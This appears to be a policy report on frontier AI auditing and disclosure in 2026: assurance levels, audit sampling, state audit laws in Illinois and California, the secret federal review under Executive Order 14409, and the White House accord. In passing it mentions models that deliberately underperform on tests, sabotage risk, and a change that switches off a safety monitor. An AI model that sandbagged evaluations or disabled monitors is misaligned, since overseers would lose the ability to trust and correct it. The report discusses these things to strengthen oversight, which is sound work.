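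Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that saw the tests might train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the tests to run in an environment that the developer cannot observe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, using software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

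### Four levels of assurance

The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are its authors' rough estimates, and the dates are the ones they expected as of January 2026. In dating the two highest levels, they assumed that large investments would soon follow.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through black-box access; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
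| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to models' internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

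At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, reads what the company provides and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. It would notice a model that readily writes working attack code, or an obvious mismatch between the company's policy and its paperwork. It would probably miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, and it could not detect a model the company had not disclosed. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

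An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests, looks for signs that a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. It also reads release checklists and asks staff how the company makes decisions in practice. This should expose careless safety work and selective reporting of good results. But the auditor still assumes that the records it sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

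At AAL-3, several auditors work at the company over a period of years and can examine anything in it. Software alerts them to changes, and an oversight body reads their full reports. The company is not allowed to pay the auditors. They should catch most concealment, including a large secret training run, if the computing records are reliable. They could still miss a sophisticated deception in which someone had tampered with the monitoring software.

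AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. It borrows methods from arms control. Inspectors arrive at short notice, run destructive tests on samples of hardware, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Governments might want this if they had to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 seems to be the lowest level that is of much use for checking a standard question set, because an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's word for many of the answers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can afford the audits.

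### What a random sample can find

Auditors cannot read every record, so they draw samples. In an invented example, a developer says that human experts reviewed 40,000 of the changes its models made to its training code last year, but nobody reviewed 200 of them (0.5%). The chance that 300 randomly chosen records are all accurate is 0.995^300, or about 22%, so the auditor has about a 78% chance of finding at least one false record. With a sample of 600, that chance rises to about 95%.

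The size of the whole set hardly matters as long as it is large. A sample of 600 would work almost as well on four million records with the same error rate. By the same calculation, an auditor that checks 600 records and finds nothing wrong can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of all the records are false, but it cannot say that none are.

This method fails if the developer chooses which records the auditor checks. The developer could pick 600 of the 39,800 accurate ones, leaving the auditor no chance of finding a false one. A larger sample would not help unless it exceeded 39,800 records. The selection can be skewed even if nobody intends to deceive, because staff asked for examples will naturally hand over the tidiest files.

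A dishonest developer could also let the auditor sample at random from an incomplete list. If it first deleted 160 of the 200 false records, a sample of 600 would include at least one of the remaining 40 only about 45% of the time. The auditor should therefore compare the list with something that nobody prepared for the audit, such as a code repository's automatic log of every change.

The auditor also has to recognise false records. If a reviewer clicked "approve" without reading the change, the record looks the same as an honest one. An auditor who recognises only half of the false records needs a sample of 600, instead of 300, for a 78% chance of catching at least one. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a single grave event. If just one of the 40,000 changes switched off a safety monitor, a sample of 600 would have a 1.5% chance of including it. Auditors therefore also select some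 records based on risk, as the US regulator of accounting firms does when it chooses which audits to inspect.

Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections against selective disclosure, including comparing a company's public and private documents, giving employees safe reporting channels, and rewarding those who use them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditing standards already allow.

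### Publishing findings without the secrets

Under the paper's proposal, the company's board and senior executives would get the full audit report, and in some cases so would a regulator. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The summary would follow a standard form and give the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. The report would also list anything the auditor left out and why, including areas where the company denied it access.

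An auditor's public report can tell readers a good deal without helping an attacker. For example, an auditor could write that it repeated 12 of a company's 60 biological tests, got the same result in 11, and found that the model did markedly better in the twelfth than the company had reported. There is also a small precedent for checking redactions. METR read an unredacted safety document from Anthropic, so it could say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

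The company would see a draft first and could correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want the record to include the company's objections and the auditor's replies, so that readers can tell whether a finding changed under pressure. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions until a standard-setting body exists.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state which model version and safeguards each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse if these change materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for changes in behaviour between reviews.

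### Illinois requires a yearly audit

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely resembles California's SB 53, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, ten framework topics, and thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call its audit requirement a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

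From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with the Act's main section. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to do so. The main section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to check whether the developer follows its framework and whether any of its statements about catastrophic risk are materially false.

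The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, because the Act sets no minimum standard for one. A developer that promises little can therefore get a clean report. The auditor also does not have to check that the developer reported every safety incident it should have, because the duty to report them is in a separate section. This is a strange omission, since outsiders cannot find unreported incidents themselves.

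The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the audit's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Act does not set an assurance level, so either a few weeks of reading documents or several months of repeating tests might satisfy it. Readers will have to study the description of methods to judge how far to rely on a favourable opinion.

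Developers must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including the full text of anything they published with redactions. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, although an auditor could hardly verify much without them. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and forbid copies. These limits make sense for the raw results of a weapons test. If a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would have few records, and nobody could later check whether the audit was sound.

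Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on what it finds. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron, and it does not require the developer to change auditors periodically.

### Who sees the Illinois report

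Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, they are entitled only to a version "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in California, and must explain them as far as it safely can.

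| Document | The public | State officials | The auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency reports | Redacted version | Redacted version | Full version |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing | The summaries | The summaries |
| Incident reports | Nothing directly; legislators get anonymised totals every year from 2029 | The reports | Outside the required audit |
| Audit report | Summary and redacted copy | Redacted copy | Full version |

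So the audit has almost no confidential tier. Officials receive developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the auditors' full reports on those developers. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted report on request. The Illinois Act does exempt unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. Sending officials every full report under the same exemption would have been simpler and added little risk of a leak.

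The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, so the public may not see the first one until well after January 2028.

If a developer fails to have the audit done, only the attorney general can seek a fine, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved, though the harm to its reputation would presumably be greater than the fine. The emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file a statement of its owners and contacts or to correct a false one. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

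Under the Illinois law, a developer may comply with a federal law instead if the state designates that law as an equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least as strict in substance as the state's. A federal law with weaker audit requirements would therefore not exempt developers from the Illinois audit under this clause, though Congress could still override the state law directly.

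### California regulates the auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. His office described them as first-in-the-nation safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But neither law requires developers to be audited. SB 813 states that nobody has to hire a verification organisation or have an audit to develop, release or operate an AI model, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

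Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can become "independent verification organizations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have skilled staff, credible methods and enough independence from the companies they assess. Auditors may accept payment from those companies at market rates if it does not depend on the result. Safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards. The agency must also set out procedures for withdrawing recognition, taking account of misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each recognised organisation must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

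The duty in AB 1405 falls on auditors. By January 1, 2029, the agency must set up a public registry, charge auditors an annual fee and let people report misconduct, according to the official digest on CalMatters. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, without registering. An auditor who checked a developer's compliance with SB 53 would have to register, but a researcher who only measured what a model can do probably would not.

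An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit. If an approved body had certified a model and someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

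Dropping the presumption was probably right. Nobody has yet shown that a certified model is safer, and a developer could have used a lenient auditor's certificate against the people its model harmed. Brundage and colleagues also warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit. But without the presumption, developers have little reason to pay for a voluntary Californian audit.

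The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua, it argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to align its rules with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that a company has already undergone to meet similar requirements. OpenAI supported both bills and called for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements from Congress.

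Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, just as California is due to publish its criteria and a year before the registry has to open. The first compulsory audits may therefore take place before any state has approved an auditor.

A new California bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Rules on development could cover models that a company uses only internally, for which SB 53 requires no transparency report. The bill was still new in December 2026, and legislators had removed a much more modest audit clause from SB 53 the year before.

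### Too few qualified auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff. Conventional security auditing is a much larger and more mature field, but its auditors have less experience with problems specific to AI, such as attacks that corrupt a model's training data.

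The shortage may be manageable for moderate audits. The US Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. If an AAL-2 audit took six people six months, auditing 15 companies every year would occupy 45 people full-time, a large but feasible share of the present workforce. Continuous audits at AAL-3, or audits of every company that builds products on frontier models, would need far more people.

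Illinois lets an auditor qualify if it has experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore win the contract and hire a specialist laboratory to run the tests. The paper favours such arrangements if one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. However, a lead auditor might approve the specialists' work without being able to judge it. To increase the supply of qualified auditors, the paper proposes accrediting individuals at several levels, with extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity, and training academics who already have most of the technical skills.

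Accountants are already entering the field. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification that covers the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification may help a company decide whether to buy an AI product, but the ability to assess products does not guarantee that an auditor can judge whether a frontier developer has control of an unreleased model.

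The risk of being sued could deter some qualified auditors. Audit organisations are usually much smaller than the developers they audit, and a developer might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. Auditors may therefore avoid the riskiest companies, where their work would be most valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They add that this protection must not leave injured people with nobody to sue.

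### Payment and other ties

Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor can still fear losing next year's contract over a harsh report. Neither state adopted random assignment, payment from a central pool or repeat measurements, the measures that made factory auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in sensitive industries, or a levy on AI companies. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026 but chose none of these, because evidence on how well they work is scarce. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they pay for the harm that a lenient auditor misses. That argument is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot pay out more than it has. Some insurers are also already trying to exclude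 harm caused by AI from their policies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit evaluators, provide funding and protect their independence. It argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they selected. Developers do choose most of their outside evaluators, but "entirely" is a slight overstatement because British and American government institutes also test models. A clearinghouse could apply the lessons from Gujarat if developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse picked each company's auditor. A law would have to require participation, or the least careful developers could decline. The clearinghouse would also concentrate power, so industry influence over it could compromise every audit at once.

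Evaluators who depend on voluntary access may also soften their conclusions so that they can see the next model. A legal duty to admit auditors reduces that pressure but does not remove it as long as the developer can choose a different auditor. Many experts also own shares in AI companies or used to work for one. Excluding all of them would shrink an already small pool, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, and limit recent employees to narrow technical tasks.

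Accountants treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that specializes in frontier AI could hardly stay below that limit because it has so few possible clients. Illinois avoids the problem by leaving "financial interest" undefined, so courts or the attorney general may have to decide whether the phrase covers an auditor that earns half its income from one developer, or one whose staff own the developer's shares.

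### Audits that become a formality

Companies can learn to satisfy an auditor's checklist without becoming safer, and a checklist written for one year's models may be useless for the next year's. Europe's platform audits have shown that auditors can confine themselves to paperwork and that companies can define their own compliance. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose fixing the purpose of an audit but letting auditors choose their methods and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. Auditors would write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results. Companies would promise not to train on the test questions, and auditors could plant distinctive text among the questions to check later whether a company had broken that promise.

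Those measures help only if the auditor is competent and honest. The paper proposes a body modelled on the US regulator of accounting firms, which would inspect auditors, repeat some of their work and revoke the credentials of bad ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees the question of who audits the auditors as a giant loophole in the White House's accord with AI companies. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter accreditation, but the point also applies to Illinois, where nobody has the job of inspecting auditors.

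California comes closer, since it can withdraw recognition from a verification organisation and take complaints about registered auditors, but complaints are a weak substitute for inspections. The people best placed to complain about a careless audit work for the auditor or the developer, and a developer that has just received a favourable report has no reason to object. If an inspector repeated even a few audits each year, chosen unpredictably, auditors would have a reason to be careful with all of them. Standard questions would make inspections easier, because the inspector could see whether one auditor kept finding fewer false answers than others who had checked answers to the same questions.

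## Secret federal review and the White House accord, June to December 2026

While Illinois and California were passing laws on auditors, the Trump administration set up its own review of frontier models under largely secret rules. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let federal agencies test their most capable models before release. Officials get access to the models, and a few chosen companies have seen the rules, but the public has seen almost nothing.

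### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Biden's 2023 order let developers work out from their planned computing power whether they would have to report, but they cannot predict coverage this way under Trump's order because the trigger is a score on a secret test. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

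A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, officials could have it from August 2. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before its public release.

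All of this is voluntary. The order cites the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws but no particular statute, and it states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required one without a statute. The Congressional Research Service warned Congress in July that the scheme would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

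The disclaimer covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control.

The order does not require a report to the public or to Congress. It makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and it lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press.

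### Two releases held back

On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that had run Biden's survey of developers, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. BIS had never before used its export powers to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing for the government's records. The Brennan Center (2026) called the directive a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. If that is right, Anthropic presumably suspended the models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in 90 minutes.

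Hyperdimensional attributes the controls to "security fears", and the Congressional Research Service mentions the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for trusted partners whom the government did not name. BIS lifted the controls entirely on June 30. Protect Democracy's filing identifies no published standard that Anthropic had failed when the controls began on June 12 or had met by the time they ended.

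OpenAI's case involved no public order. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were, saying the government had asked for this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. These details come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent was voluntary "in name only".

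*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to the report, a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

The official's denial may be legally accurate, since no developer needs a licence. It is less convincing as an account of OpenAI's position in late June, when a competitor had just lost two models at 90 minutes' notice and had not fully regained them. We can only guess at OpenAI's motives, and the think tank concedes that the restriction on Anthropic may have been legitimate. But both cases came before the administration finished its review framework, so neither company could have known the rules in advance.

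### A framework that few have read

The administration completed the framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and a White House official acknowledged to Axios that the framework was unclassified. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

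Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly through people briefed on White House meetings, who spoke to Axios and whose accounts Protect Democracy relays in its filing. By these accounts, the framework applies to closed-source systems with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it doesn't clearly define either "advanced capabilities" or the threat. During a 30-day review, officials from several parts of the administration would examine the model in a high-security environment that logs everyone's access. The company's own employees would have restricted access. A strict restriction would interrupt internal deployment, which the California and New York laws only require developers to describe.

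The framework leaves out open-source models, according to the same accounts. This is a large gap because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, whereas officials can still ask OpenAI to narrow access to a model that runs on servers it controls.

On August 4 the White House went through the framework with selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers, who know what the reviewers want, over competitors who have to guess.

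Protect Democracy had already tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act. On August 7 it asked four agencies for the complete framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. After three weeks, no agency had produced a record, and it sued on September 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

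The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they showed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. The public still did not know what qualifies a model as covered, which companies take part, or what law the government relies on. In mid-September, Protect Democracy expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether a developer under review may share its model with a foreign government.

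### What developers, customers and Congress could learn

A large developer and a start-up can both ask the government whether a model is covered. The large developer, with good contacts in Washington, may also have attended the August briefing, while the start-up has no published text to check the answer against. Neither can predict before a training run whether the resulting model will need a review. The OpenAI case also left the timing unclear. Tech Policy Press notes that nobody outside government knows when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens if they end without a decision.

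Customers learned that the government could cut off a supplier without warning. A hospital or bank that had built its software on Fable 5 had no published criteria for judging whether this might happen again, and could not estimate how long the interruption would last. Some companies want to become trusted partners so that they can get models early. About 100 organisations had that access by August, but the government had not said how it chose them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America and reports widespread confusion about it.

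Congress knew little more. The Congressional Research Service could tell members only that the order did not define a covered model and left unclear how some tasks would be funded. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. Members have since introduced bills to replace the current arrangement with a statute, but they have had to draft them without a public record of how the reviews work, how many models officials have examined, or whether the reviews have found anything.

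### Arguments over secrecy

The government has good reasons to classify its tests. A foreign intelligence service that knew which hacking skills the NSA measures, and what score it considers worrying, would learn something about American defences. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold.

Confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to take part. The Congressional Research Service expects reviewers to ask probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, which no developer would want its competitors to read. It also warns that collecting such details in federal systems makes those systems a target. Even the list of trusted partners could help an attacker, since it would show where to look for a powerful model outside its developer's defences.

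Vice President JD Vance has defended the wider approach, saying that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Informal cooperation can move faster than rulemaking, and officials can quickly change an unpublished framework when a new model surprises them.

Most critics accept that the government should review models and keep the tests secret. In May, before the president signed the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to him to support screening. The group asked for a public catalogue of evaluation methods and findings that would leave out trade secrets and dangerous details. It also wanted classified reports to Congress, audits by the Government Accountability Office, and recusal rules for reviewers whose agency was in a legal dispute with the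 developer.

An article in Tech Policy Press cites export controls on encryption and computer hardware as a precedent. For decades the government published the key lengths and processor speeds that made a product subject to the controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The article proposes a fixed time limit for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

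The case for secrecy applies to the benchmarks and the companies' technical details, but not to much of the procedure. Developers can evade a published threshold, as the article itself accepts for computing power, but publishing time limits, appeal rights and yearly totals would not help anyone hack a power grid or cheat on a test. Bank examiners' grades are also secret, but every bank knows which subjects they cover. A developer not included in the August briefing does not know which subjects the federal review covers.

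Critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that, under secret rules, a president could give one political party's committee early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold back a company's release while letting a competitor's through. It does not claim that either has happened. The worry is sharper because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, before BIS acted against the company. Published criteria would also protect the government, since officials could point to them if accused of punishing a critic.

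Without such criteria, outsiders have to rely on the reviewers' independence. As of November, officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre's assessments would be a more useful check on the White House if its staff did not report there, though this arrangement does not prove that anyone changed a technical finding.

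### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has an AI division. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

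Each company committed to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, adopt technical safety controls, and have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The accord set no dates. In October the president chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force soon told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

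On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
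| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. That would be progress, because nobody else has got all six to agree to an outside check. The dates are also specific enough that journalists can ask each company on January 1 which auditor it has hired.

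### What the accord leaves open

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. The administration has other ways to apply pressure, as Anthropic found in June, but has not said it would use them over a late audit. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, since a company need only "aim" to hold the meeting.

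The auditor's task is to monitor model safety, which could mean anything from a few weeks of black-box tests to a long inquiry into unreleased models. The published commitments do not specify the assurance level, the auditor's access, or whether the auditor must judge the company's safety framework.

The deadlines make this harder because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for their controls. An auditor that starts at once will have little to audit against except the company's existing policies. Each company will then set its own standards, so six companies could adopt six different minimums.

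Companies also have only four weeks to find an auditor in a field with a few hundred specialists. Some may extend a contract with an evaluator they already use. That would meet the deadline, and the evaluator would know the company, but the developer would have chosen and presumably paid its own evaluator.

Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no findings a year later without violating the accord. The published list of commitments also does not mention releasing the auditor's report to the public or the task force, so a developer could receive a damning report in 2027 and show it to nobody outside its board. By contrast, the companies promised in 2023 to publish reports on their significant new models, and Illinois will require a redacted copy of each audit.

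## Proposals in Congress and from industry for splitting public and confidential answers, 2026

Several bills and blueprints of 2026 would replace the unpublished federal review with public rules. Most would require developers to publish how they handle severe risks. The proposals differ on who checks what developers publish, which information only officials see, whether anyone can stop a release, and what happens to the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

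Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Disclosure rules from the Federal Trade Commission

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what information the makers of "high-impact" models must publish and what they must give the commission confidentially, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), which presented the bill in March.

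According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the minimum public answers include the source, size, and composition of a model's training data, the model's intended uses and known risks, a summary of test results, and how the company responds to incidents. Most of these answers describe a product on sale. They would help a hospital or a lender choose a model, but outsiders would learn little from them about a model that a developer uses only in-house. The test results may also come entirely from the company's own staff.

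FedScoop reports that the FTC would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice and would have to notify the company at least two weeks before acting. Small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period. Fully open-source models would be exempt, which would spare volunteers some paperwork but would also exempt large companies that release their models this way. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, but they can't learn from testing what data went into it.

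Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supports the bill and also has a broader plan. ARI spokesman Chris MacKenzie argues that transparency gives companies a reason to "race to the top" on safety and privacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

In September, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced another transparency bill that the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC has long punished companies for false claims, but it would need specialists or an outside auditor to catch a false claim about a model's dangerous capabilities.

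### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June, covering topics from cybersecurity to workforce training. Its rules for frontier developers led to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

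The June draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill instead has three tiers, set out in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
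|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
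| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold fairly little. A laboratory that sold nothing while it worked on a very powerful model would still avoid the framework and the audit.

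The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The thresholds would need to fall if better algorithms keep making it possible to reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power. Congress would have to amend the law to cover a model that matched today's best with a tenth of the computing power.

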